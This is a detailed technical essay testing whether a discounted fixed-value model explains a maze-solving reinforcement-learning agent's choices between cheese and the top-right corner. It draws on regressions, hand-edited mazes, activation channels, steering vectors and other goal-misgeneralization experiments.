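The choice of mazes may also bias the result. The mouse almost always finds cheese in the 5×5 training region, so including mazes with cheese there would by itself make cheese near the corner look attractive. The paper lists removing these mazes as a step, but Grietzer and Turner arrived at the same 5,239 mazes and mention only the removal of mazes without decision squares. If the paper is right, the effect holds even when all the cheese is outside the training region, but if the mazes are still in the sample, they account for some unknown part of the effect.

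Across the thirteen networks, the coefficient does not appear to shrink as the training region grows. It is −1.726 for the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region, where we might have expected the cheese's distance from the corner to matter much less. It is hard to conclude much from this, because there are only about 550 mazes per network, and probably few failures among them for the larger regions.

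#### Steps to the cheese

The effect of the number of steps to the cheese is also well supported. Its coefficient never changed sign in the team's checks and is negative for all thirteen networks. Results from hand-edited mazes are consistent with this. It is also the effect that the discounted fixed-value model most obviously predicts.

But discounting may not be the only cause. The regression predicts whether the mouse reached the cheese, so some of the −0.577 may reflect mistakes along the way. A regression on the action probabilities at the decision square would avoid this problem, but Grietzer and Turner considered those statistics too laborious to collect.

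#### Straight-line distance to the cheese

The evidence is much weaker for an effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Turner proposed testing for this effect before the project began because shard theory led him to expect it. An effect predicted in advance deserves more credit than one found by searching through eleven features, but the coefficient for this distance is zero in three of the thirteen networks and positive in another.

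Removing this feature from the main regression lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. On a second, independent batch of 10,000 runs, removing it did not lower accuracy. Turner mentioned this failure to replicate in a comment on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues and had no explanation for it. The paper reports only that its conclusions held on another dataset of 10,000 mazes. It also states that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

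Grietzer and Turner's earlier account gives this feature a coefficient of −0.523 in the six-feature regression, but the paper gives +0.523. The other coefficients in the two tables are identical. The paper's text, like the earlier account, says that the sign never changed, and the feature has a negative coefficient both by itself and in the three-feature regression. The paper's table is probably missing a minus sign. If the plus sign were correct, the feature would fail the team's test for a trustworthy effect.

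The discounted fixed-value model therefore faces a strong objection based on the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and a weak one based on the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese.

### The "strange" positive coefficients

The regression in the first write-up by Mini and colleagues had four features. The team fitted it on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more, where it reached 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%. Three of the features are discussed above. The fourth is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient was +1.326, meaning that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was farther from the region.

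Shard theory had led the team to expect the opposite, and they wrote that they were confused. The coefficient was negative when they used this feature alone, but removing the feature from the four-feature regression clearly reduced its accuracy. They suspected a statistical artifact, and Grietzer and Turner later stood by that view.

Grietzer and Turner found a similar oddity in the number of steps from the cheese to the corner. This feature has a negative coefficient when used alone, but a coefficient of +1.099 when added to the three main features. Adding it raises the accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%. They decided not to interpret the coefficient because its sign had flipped and they could think of no intuitive mechanism to explain it.

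But the discounted fixed-value model predicts this sign. The steps from the cheese to the corner equal d_c + d_k, and the regression already includes d_c, so the new feature in effect measures d_k. The positive coefficient therefore means the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the corner is farther away.

The sign flip is not suspicious here either, because both signs are possible under the model when this distance is the only feature. Keeping only features with a constant sign will tend to discard this part of the discounting effect even when it is real.

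A commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues made this point about the fourth feature. The commenter expected a longer walk to the top right to favour the cheese, the opposite of the effect of more steps to the cheese. One difficulty is that the fourth feature measures straight-line distance, while the argument is about walking distance.

Grietzer and Turner also ran a regression with both of the odd features, so we can compare the coefficients as each one enters:

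| Feature | Three features | Plus steps, cheese to corner | Plus straight-line distance, decision square to region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
| Steps, cheese to corner | | +1.099 | +0.038 |
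| Straight-line distance, decision square to region | | | +1.239 |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

The second column offers the discounted fixed-value model some support. When the steps from the cheese to the corner enter the regression, the coefficient for d_c goes from −0.577 to −1.211, slightly more than double. The algebra predicts roughly this if extra steps to the corner help the cheese about as much as extra steps to the cheese hurt it. The new feature contains d_c, with a positive coefficient, and the coefficient for d_c itself has to grow to cancel that. (The prediction is only rough, since it assumes that d_k is unrelated to the three features already in the regression.)

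When the regression also includes the straight-line distance from the decision square to the region (third column), the coefficient for the steps from the cheese to the corner falls almost to zero. This removes most of the support for discounting by steps, because if the mouse were discounting that way, we would expect the steps to keep most of the weight.

Another explanation for the positive coefficients involves no discounting. The decision square, the cheese and the corner form a triangle, and the regression already includes the straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and from the cheese to the corner. With those two sides fixed, the third is longest when the cheese lies directly between the decision square and the corner. For example, if the cheese is 4 squares from the decision square and 6 from the corner, the distance from the decision square to the corner can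 range from 2, when the cheese and the corner are in opposite directions, to 10, when the cheese is straight ahead on the way to the corner.

A long third side therefore means the cheese lies towards the top right from the fork. A mouse that tends to go up and to the right would reach such cheese more often, even if the number of steps to the corner had no effect on its choices. This explanation also fits the third column better, because it depends on straight-line distances.

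The third column isn't decisive, since the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the fork to the corner are presumably strongly correlated, and a regression may give one of them nearly all the weight by chance. The column's extra 0.4 points of accuracy amount to about 21 mazes. So the team was probably wrong to dismiss the positive coefficients as artifacts, but it doesn't follow that the mouse discounts the corner by the number of steps.

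The same table strengthens the main objection to the discounted fixed-value model. The regression in the second column includes both d_c and d_c + d_k, which together determine d_k, so it controls, at least linearly, for every variable that matters in the model. If the model were correct, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner would have a coefficient of zero. Its coefficient is −2.181, the largest in the regression in absolute value.

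### What a linear formula can miss

All these regressions assume that each extra unit of distance changes the log-odds by the same amount. MacDiarmid, one of the paper's co-authors, checked this for the position of the cheese. Commenting as monte m, he posted heatmaps of how often the mouse found the cheese at each horizontal and vertical offset from the corner, using 10,000 mazes with decision squares. The mouse always found the cheese in the 5×5 training region. Beyond that, its success clearly depended on the offset, but not linearly. He added that the plots are not direct evidence of causation. Only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so the heatmaps mix the effect of the offset with the effect of maze size. The 5×5 block of offsets with the fewest runs also has only 35, so its standard error is up to 8 percentage points.

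If the true relationship is curved, a linear regression can give weight to a feature that has no effect of its own. One commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues suspected that something like this explained their results. With Boltzmann noise, for example, the choice moves towards 50:50 in a large maze, where both discounted values are small. Since the mouse gets the cheese 71% of the time on average, this would lower its success in large mazes. Any feature that tends to grow with maze size, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, could then get a negative coefficient.

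This could have somewhat exaggerated the −2.181, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole effect. Boltzmann noise doesn't change the signs of the two effects, so only a larger d_c can make the cheese less likely, and the distance from the cheese to the corner is almost unrelated to d_c. Curvature alone is therefore unlikely to make that distance the strongest negative influence in the data. A regression that let d_c and d_k have any nonlinear effect, separately and in combination, would settle this, but the team reported only linear regressions.

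## What edited mazes and matched pairs show

In random mazes, the distances tend to change together, and a regression can only estimate each one's contribution. Editing a maze by hand can change one distance without changing the others. Mini and colleagues built a graphical maze editor that made such edits easy.

Editing also avoids most of the noise. The network always gives the same probabilities for the same picture, so Grietzer and Turner could read the probability of the first move towards the cheese directly from its output before and after an edit. The difference has no sampling error, even with a single pair of mazes. But the edit may have changed something else that matters, and other mazes may give a different result.

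Edits to a maze should follow the maze generator's rules. Otherwise, the mouse may change its behaviour just because the maze is unlike any it saw in training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an independent analysis of the same network, points out that if we count rows and columns from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always corridor and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. Only the other squares vary, and they depend on each other. In the small example maze, the squares to the left of the cheese and above it are walls, so the square to its right has to be corridor for the cheese to be reachable. Opening a single wall creates a loop, and closing a single corridor square cuts off part of the maze, so the smallest edit that follows the rules opens one square and closes another.

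Here are two edits of the example maze that follow the rules:

```
Shorter path to the cheese     Cheese nearer the corner

.  .  .  .  .  .  T            .  .  .  .  .  .  T
.  #  .  #  .  #  .            .  #  #  #  #  #  .
.  #  .  #  .  #  .            .  #  C  .  .  #  .
.  #  #  #  #  #  .            .  #  #  #  .  #  .
D  .  .  .  .  #  .            D  .  .  .  .  #  .
.  #  .  #  .  #  .            .  #  #  #  .  #  .
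M  #  C  #  .  #  .            M  #  .  .  .  #  .
```

In the original maze, the cheese is 8 steps from the decision square D and the corner is 10. The left edit shortens the path to the cheese to 4 steps. D, C and T stay where they were, so the straight-line distances don't change. The path to the corner is still 10 steps.

The right edit flips the hooked corridor upwards. The cheese is still 8 steps and 2.8 squares from D, and the corner is still 10 steps away, but the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner drops from 7.2 to 4.5. The discounted fixed-value model predicts more cheese-seeking in the left maze than in the original, and no change in the right one. (The board is so small that the right edit puts the cheese inside the 5×5 training region. A real test would need a larger maze.)

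### A longer path to the same cheese

Grietzer and Turner found that adding steps between the decision square and the cheese, while keeping all straight-line distances the same, reliably makes the mouse less likely to move towards the cheese, as the discounted fixed-value model predicts. Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes that differ in this way, and the policy is far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

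Extra steps to the cheese affect the agent's first move at the decision square, before any slips along the way can occur. Slips may contribute to the regression coefficient for steps to the cheese, but they can't explain this effect.

However, an effect this large is hard to explain if the mouse discounts only slightly. If it chooses noisily based on the logarithm of the discounted values, n extra steps lower the log-odds of choosing the cheese by β·ln(1/γ)·n. Suppose an edit adds 10 steps and the probability of the first move falls from 80% to 20%. The log-odds then fall by about 2.8, which requires β ≈ 2.6 if γ = 0.9. With the training discount factor of 0.999, it requires β ≈ 277, and a mouse with that β would choose the cheese about 94% of the time if it were worth just 1% more than an equally distant corner.

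The edits don't favour discounting over shard theory, which also predicts the effect, since training mostly reinforced turning towards cheese at close range.

### Equal paths, different straight lines

To separate the two accounts, we have to hold both step distances fixed and change a straight-line distance. Grietzer and Turner illustrate a pair of mazes that differ in this way, and the discounted fixed-value model predicts almost the same choice in both. But they don't report how the trained network behaved there, so the evidence has to come from their other edits.

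Grietzer and Turner describe extensive but non-rigorous experience with edits that changed the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. They say these edits raised or lowered cheese-seeking and had few side effects. If the steps to the corner stayed the same, the results directly contradict the discounted fixed-value model. But Grietzer and Turner don't report the probabilities, number of mazes, or step distances for these edits, so their claim deserves less weight than a published set of edited mazes would.

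The researchers described their edits of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese as "mixed and limited". They found the results often suggestive but hard to interpret, and said such mazes are harder to produce.

In the example maze, we can't change this distance alone by moving the cheese. The cheese would have to stay about 7.2 squares from the corner in a straight line, and the only other square at that distance is the decision square. We would have to move the decision square instead and rebuild the corridors around it so that both paths kept their lengths. It would then be hard to say which change had affected the mouse. The edits therefore add little to the weak statistical evidence for this effect.

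### A detour taken and a detour refused

Mini and colleagues illustrate the influence of the top-right corner with two mazes. In one, the mouse leaves its route to the corner and walks four steps to get the cheese. In the other, it stays on its route although the cheese is only two steps away. The second cheese is also closer in a straight line, at 2 squares instead of about 2.8, but it is much farther from the corner. Turner cited this pair in reply to the commenter who suspected that nonlinear relationships explained the corner's apparent influence. He was confident that the effect was real, but not that the network uses exactly this distance.

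Whether the pair contradicts the discounted fixed-value model depends on the steps to the corner. Let k_take be the number of steps from the decision square to the corner in the maze where the mouse takes the cheese, and k_refuse the number in the maze where it refuses. If θ is the model's threshold for d_c − d_k, the two choices require

4 − k_take < θ < 2 − k_refuse

which is possible only if

k_take > k_refuse + 2

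The model can explain both choices only if the corner is more than two steps farther away in the maze where the mouse takes the cheese. This seems unlikely, because the cheese it refuses is two squares from its starting point in the bottom left, so nearly the whole route to the corner is still ahead. In a 13×13 maze, for example, that route would take at least 24 steps, so the mouse in the other maze would have to be more than 26 steps from the corner when it turned off for the cheese. But the cheese it takes is much closer to the corner, so it probably has fewer steps left when it turns off. In that case, the model predicts that a mouse willing to walk four steps for the cheese would also be willing to walk two, which is the opposite of what happened.

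The model could still fit both choices if the maze with the longer detour were much larger, or if its last stretch wound back and forth, since a point close to the corner in a straight line can still be a long walk from it. The choices are harder to fit if a patient mouse counts both goals. Such a mouse goes first to the goal with more value per step, so the two choices would require k_take to be more than twice k_refuse.

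This pair is only anecdotal evidence, because Mini and colleagues picked it to illustrate an effect they had already found, and because the two mazes differ in more than the position of the cheese.

#### Cheese in the bottom-right corner

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* used a larger sample of 1,000 mazes, each 15×15 squares with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner. The unmodified network reached the cheese in about 40% of them. The paper used 15×15 mazes because the success rate in 25×25 mazes was "extremely low".

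The discounted fixed-value model does not easily explain this drop. The mouse takes the same path to the decision square whichever goal it chooses, so d_c − d_k equals the steps from the start to the cheese minus the steps from the start to the top-right corner. Cheese in the bottom right will usually be nearer to the start than the top-right corner is. In a 15×15 maze, the shortest possible path is 14 steps to the cheese and 28 to the corner. In a 25×25 maze, it is 24 and 48. The difference therefore tends to grow with maze size, which under this model should make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese.

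Noise doesn't easily explain the drop either. Boltzmann noise pushes choices in large mazes towards 50:50, not towards the corner. Mistakes along the way are also an unlikely cause, because the mouse almost always reached the cheese in its training mazes, where it usually had to walk farther. But the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner grows from 14 squares to 24, and the regressions link that distance to less cheese-seeking. The comparison would be stronger if it used an exact rate for the large mazes and excluded mazes without a decision square.

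### Maps of the policy at every square

All the comparisons so far concern which goal the mouse chooses in a maze. To find out whether it sticks to that choice, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on every free square in turn and ran the network once for each. They drew the result as a map of arrows, with the components

x = P(right) − P(left)

y = P(up) − P(down)

A long arrow to the right means the mouse will very probably move right from that square. Because the network has no memory, the probabilities behind the arrows completely describe the mouse's behaviour in that maze, including on squares it would seldom reach.

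The arrows leave out some of this information. Five action probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in four independent ways, but an arrow shows only two. A missing arrow could mean that the mouse stands still or that it is equally likely to go left and right. The difference matters on the branch to the cheese, so a careful test should use the separate probabilities, which Mini and colleagues also plotted in some of their maps.

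#### What a consistent mouse would look like

Under the discounted fixed-value model, the mouse's preference for the cheese over the corner only grows as it moves along the branch toward the cheese. If it prefers the cheese at the decision square, it should be more likely to go on than to turn back at every square from there to the cheese. If it prefers the corner at the decision square, it should at first be more likely to turn back, but it may switch, at most once, to going on when it is close enough to the cheese.

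Suppose the corridor to the cheese in the example maze were 12 steps long instead of 8, with values of 10 for the cheese and 12 for the corner and γ = 0.9. At the decision square, the mouse prefers the corner. Starting from one step into the corridor, it is 11 steps from both goals and still prefers the corner. Starting from two steps in, the cheese is worth 3.49 and the corner 3.39, so it goes to the cheese, as it would from every square further along. A map of this mouse's choices would show a patch of squares around the cheese leading to the cheese and all other squares leading to the corner.

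The real maps often look much like this. Mini and colleagues describe a typical one in which the policy goes to the cheese when near it and otherwise heads towards the top right. A mouse with fixed goal values would also produce such a map, even though it may look as if the mouse changes its mind. The map would count against dynamic consistency only if the mouse switched from going on to turning back as it got closer to the cheese.

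A small drop in the probability of continuing is weaker evidence, because the network may just spread probability more evenly across moves at a bend than in a straight corridor.

#### Seed 59,195

Mini and colleagues highlight the maze with random seed 59,195, where the mouse is three tiles north of the cheese and still goes to the top-right corner. The map shows a steady preference for the corner, with arrows leading past the cheese to the top right. There is no sign that the mouse was heading for the cheese and then gave up, although its route looks like a striking change of plan.

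The discounted fixed-value model can explain this maze if the corner is valuable enough. Suppose the three tiles are three steps and the corner is 20 steps from the mouse. The threshold must then be below −17, so the mouse will choose the cheese only if it is at least 18 steps closer than the corner. It is harder for the same threshold to explain other mazes too. With these numbers, the mouse that took the four-step detour must have been more than 21 steps from the corner when it turned off.

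#### Where to look for reversals

The effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is the hardest to reconcile with the discounted fixed-value model, but it cannot by itself make the mouse turn back. That distance stays the same wherever the mouse goes, so an agent could care less about cheese far from the corner and still keep the same priorities throughout a maze.

The straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese is different because it can grow while the number of steps shrinks. In the original example maze, after two steps along the branch, the mouse is 2 squares from the cheese in a straight line and has six steps left. Two steps later, at the first bend, it has four steps left but is 2.8 squares away. If this distance affects the policy strongly enough, the mouse could set off for the cheese and turn back just before the bend. Hooked corridors are therefore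 the best places to look for a reversal, though of the three effects, this one has the weakest evidence.

The published maps can't show how common reversals are, because Mini and colleagues chose interesting ones from mazes small enough to read. They warn that the selection gives a "somewhat slanted view" because they wanted examples of the mouse competently pursuing each destination. A fair test would count the reversals across every square on the cheese branch in thousands of random mazes. Neither Mini and colleagues nor Grietzer and Turner report such a count.

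Nearly all the edits and maps also come from the one 5×5 network. Turner checked maps for networks trained with other cheese regions and found that cheese attracted all of them locally. Even the 15×15 network sometimes went to the top-right corner, and networks that Mini retrained with the same architecture behaved similarly. These results make it less likely that the attraction to both the cheese and the corner is an accident of a single training run, but they don't show whether any of these networks would turn back on the way to the cheese.

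## What the network's internal activations show

So far, we have tested the discounted fixed-value model only against the mouse's behavior. We can also look inside the network for the quantities in the formula. If the network made its choice using this formula, it would contain a value for the cheese, a value for the corner, a path length to each, and a comparison of the two discounted values. We could then test each quantity by changing it. For example, raising the number that represents the steps to the cheese should have the same effect on the mouse's choice as lengthening the corridor.

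Finding no step count or stored discount factor in the network would not refute the model, because the mouse's behaviour can fit it without them. For example, one signal might spread from the cheese with strength 10 and another from the corner with strength 12, each losing a tenth of its remaining strength at every corridor square. A mouse with neither a step count nor a stored discount factor would behave exactly as if it had γ = 0.9 if it turned towards the stronger signal at the decision square. Examining the activations is still useful because it can show what information the network has when it chooses.

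### Channels that track the cheese

An activation is a number the network computes while turning the picture into an action. Mini and colleagues focused on a layer about halfway through the network, which has 32,768 activations. These activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid covering the whole board, so one activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half maze squares wide.

Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team found ten more channels that track the cheese. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese, with no other visible effect.

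The team used activation resampling to test whether these eleven channels carry anything besides the location of the cheese. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the location, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

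Across 200 mazes, resampling activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Activations from mazes with cheese near the top right drew the mouse there, but the mouse usually still headed for the top right when the activations came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right.

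The eleven channels probably hold little information about path length, given the 11% result. Two random mazes with cheese on the same square usually have different corridors, so the number of steps to the cheese differs too. If the channels held that number, resampling would give the network a wrong distance and should often change its choice, but it seldom does. The other 117 channels might hold path length, or later layers might compute it.

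A second measurement was less clear. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Resampled channels | Cheese in same place | Cheese in random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Turner found this result weaker than he had expected, since the cheese-tracking channels affected behaviour more than the others even when the cheese was in the same place. The team may have picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. The average also includes many corridor squares with only one sensible move, which would hide a large change at the decision square.

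### Redirecting the mouse

If the rest of the network uses the positive patch in channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false patch should attract the mouse. The team set a single activation in that channel to +5.5 and left the others unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated a normalized path probability. For a target n steps from the start, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly there:

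P_path = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root keeps long paths from scoring lower just because they are long. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when it edited all eleven channels. Even with a 0.695 probability of making the right move at each step, a mouse has only a 2.6% chance of walking ten steps without a mistake, although it can recover from many mistakes. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways the team did not find.

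The edits worked less well the more steps the target was from the path between the start and the top-right corner. For a target off that path, this distance is d_c, the number of steps from the decision square to the target, so the discounted fixed-value model predicts the same decline for cheese placed there. But targets with a large d_c also tend to be far from the path in a straight line, and the team did not separate the two distances. The unedited mouse was also less likely to go to distant targets, though the edit made it more likely to reach the target at every distance.

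An edit can also redirect a network through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* raises this concern about a key-collecting agent, in which the size of activations in shared channels indicates the current target.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also tried edits that change the whole layer at once. To compute a cheese vector, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference:

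cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations wherever the mouse was. By construction, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese when the mouse is at the starting square, but it may not do so elsewhere. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of the first move towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect. Random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the subtraction does more than disrupt the network.

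If a vector controlled the value of the cheese, V_c, adding it should make the network more likely to choose the cheese, and subtracting it should make the network less likely to. Under the logarithmic choice rule with β = 1, doubling V_c raises a 50% chance of choosing the cheese to 67%, and halving it lowers the chance to 33%. Grietzer instead suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place on the board. If so, adding it would do nothing, because the network already detects the cheese.

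Two further results support his explanation. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, the mouse also behaves the same whether the team subtracts the vector or removes the cheese, but in others its behaviour differs, so his explanation can't be complete. A commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues pointed out that subtracting the difference between the two input pictures would erase the cheese, and expected much the same in any layer still decoding the picture.

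Turner later found a vector for the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when the maze extends closer to that corner of the board. Turner therefore opened a path to a higher square in a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the new ones. Adding this vector sent the mouse to the corner in mazes where it had previously stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner could not explain why. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

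The top-right vector may also encode a location more than a value. When Turner took a vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the central part of the large maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the board, so the small maze's corner had been roughly there.

The network could still have adjustable values for its goals even though the effects are one-way. At many points, it replaces negative activations with zero, so an edit can have a strong effect in one direction and none in the other. But neither vector provides evidence of a stored V_c or V_k.

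### Location or motivation?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter objected that the channel more likely encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about its location, but it need not change how much the agent wants the cheese.

The researchers replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which is the cheese if there is any. Changing where the network locates the cheese therefore counts as changing the motivation. They also replied that different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect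 as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze.

The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans. The commenter thought the agent's values would be whichever parts did allow such control, the classic example being a utility function. The researchers agreed that this kind of editing was probably impractical for very capable systems, and said they were more interested in how motivations form.

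The objection matters more for the discounted fixed-value model than the disagreement over the word "motivation" does. The model requires the cheese's location and a value for it, and the eleven channels supply only the location. The reply about different conditions would be evidence against a single fixed value if it were well supported, but the team conceded that they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses these channels.

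Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied one of the maze networks from Langosco and colleagues with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the output. In a maze with the mouse at the top right and the cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted the top-right region strongly and the cheese only faintly. They wondered whether the network treats both places as goals and compares the time steps needed to reach them. A saliency map cannot show whether this is so, because it shows which pixels affect the output but not what the network computes from them.

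### How convolutions favour nearby things

A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small patch of the layer before it, usually 3×3. After one layer, information about a pixel has reached only its immediate neighbours, and after two layers, their neighbours. The network also shrinks the grid between some layers, so each later patch covers more of the picture.

With the usual filter sizes for this architecture, an activation in the layer with the cheese-tracking channels can depend only on pixels within 22 pixels of it horizontally and vertically, which is between eight and nine maze squares. This limit applies to distance across the image, not to the length of the path through the maze. Cheese 20 steps away at the end of a folded corridor may therefore be close enough to affect the activations at the mouse's position, while cheese 12 steps away along a straight corridor is too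 far. This makes it plausible that straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice, although the behavioural evidence is weak.

It doesn't prove that such an effect exists. Later layers extend the range, and the final layers combine information from the whole board. The filters' input also includes the walls, so they can learn to block a signal at a wall. The network must take walls into account somehow, because the mouse rarely fails to find its way in mazes like those in training. But with 15 convolutional layers, the network cannot follow a 60-step route one square at a time. If it uses the length of such a route, it has to estimate that length some other way.

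The strongest evidence against the discounted fixed-value model is the effect of the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and convolutions don't explain it. A commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues found this effect surprising because convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere. One of the researchers replied that, by the same reasoning, it should be surprising that the mouse tends to go to the top right at all. The network can treat locations differently because its final layers can give each part of the board its own weights, but the architecture doesn't imply that training would make cheese near the corner more attractive.

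### Direction channels in the last convolutional layer

The researcher who tested the network with cheese in the bottom-right corner also looked for the part that determines the mouse's direction. While comparing mazes that differed in a single wall, the researcher noticed channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. The mouse goes up when the sum of this channel's activations is high, and right when the sum of channel 73's activations is high.

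These channels are reliable when the cheese is in the 5×5 training region. The researcher took 25×25 mazes with the mouse at the decision square and channel 73 strongly active:

| | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right, towards the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| Mouse goes right, towards the corner | 0% | 65% |
| Mouse does not go right | 2% | 2% |

The mouse follows the channel equally often whether the cheese is inside or outside the training region, but when the cheese is outside, the channel usually points to the corner. Channel 121 behaves similarly, and it points to the cheese less often the farther the cheese is from the corner. The table probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region, and the researcher did not control for this.

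The researcher also checked that channel 121 affects the mouse's behaviour. In the mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the success rate from 40% to 52%. Going up is usually wrong in those mazes, so weakening the push upwards helps the mouse without changing the value of either goal.

The researcher hypothesizes that many components add to the scores of particular moves, the last layers sum these contributions, and the mouse takes the move with the highest total. The network would then compare directions, whereas the discounted fixed-value model requires a comparison between the values of two goals. Earlier layers could still compute discounted values that determine the size of each contribution. The direction channels show only that the network has begun to turn its goals into moves by the point where those channels occur, and that the same channel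 serves both goals.

The attraction to the corner is more than a habit of going up. Trim and Grayston tested a maze in which the mouse could go up or left, but only left brought it closer to the goal. The network assigned a 96% probability to going left.

### The network's value output

The network's second output, the value output, estimates the discounted reward still to come. The training algorithm used this estimate as the baseline for evaluating each action. In a training maze with the cheese d steps away, the correct value for a mouse that walks straight there is 10·γ^d before rescaling. The value output is the most obvious place to look for a representation of discounted value in the network.

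Training put little pressure on the network to measure distance precisely, because at γ = 0.999, ten extra steps to the cheese lower the correct value by only 1%. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* describes a similar problem in agents trained to play Pong, a table-tennis video game. Their value output stayed mostly constant until the ball had passed the agent.

The agent also does not use the value output to choose its moves. Turner's diagram of the maze network shows separate final layers for the value and the action probabilities, both of which take input from the same earlier layers. Mini and colleagues said in their first write-up that they planned to release work on how often the two agree in the maze, but their later paper does not report a comparison.

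Langosco and colleagues examined the value output of an agent trained on CoinRun, another Procgen game, in which the agent runs to the right to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level. After training, the value output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far, even though its value output was highest just before the wall. An agent that followed its value output would have stayed there or returned.

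The CoinRun agent had therefore learned to base its actions and its value output on different substitutes for the coin. If the maze network is similar, its value output could follow γ^d perfectly without explaining why the mouse turns towards the cheese or the corner.

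## Evidence from other trained agents

The evidence so far comes from one maze network and twelve others that differ from it mainly in where the cheese lay during training. Researchers have also trained agents that choose between keys and chests, between keys of different colours, and between coloured lines and gems. Most of these researchers were only asking whether their agents had learned the wrong values, so the experiments provide much better evidence on that question than on whether any set of fixed values with discounting fits each agent's choices.

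### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only action that earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

In the test mazes, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Collecting the surplus keys earned nothing and delayed the remaining reward, which lowered the agent's discounted return. Judged by the training reward, the agent had learned the wrong values. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn because the agent succeeded at it more often, and in training it went together with opening chests.

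But fixed values can explain the detours. Suppose the agent already holds a key, the last chest is a steps away in one direction, and a surplus key is b steps away in the other. If opening the last chest ends the episode, the agent should fetch the surplus key first when

γ^b·V_key > V_chest·[γ^a − γ^(a + 2b)]

The right side is what the agent loses by reaching the chest 2b steps later. With the chest 5 steps away, the key 20 steps away and the training discount factor γ = 0.999, the key only has to be worth 4% as much as the chest for the agent to get it first. If the episode continues after the last chest, the agent can get both objects in either order. A patient agent goes first to the object with more value per step of distance, so the key has to be worth four times as much as the chest. The same detour can therefore imply very different values for the key, depending on when the episode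 ends.

To test the model, we would need choices where the agent leaves a chest for a key, which put a lower bound on V_key/V_chest, and choices where it opens a chest first, which put an upper bound on it. Suppose the episode continues after the last chest, and the agent makes the detour above, which requires a ratio above 4. If it also opens a chest 20 steps away before fetching a key 10 steps away, the ratio must be below 0.5, so no fixed values fit both choices. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", so it probably made choices of both kinds, but they don't report the distances.

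The game shows the collected keys in the top-right corner of the picture, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. This is hard to explain with the model, because a key that the agent can never reach has a discounted value of zero, however much the agent values keys. To explain it with fixed values, we would have to add a mistaken belief that the displayed keys are in the maze.

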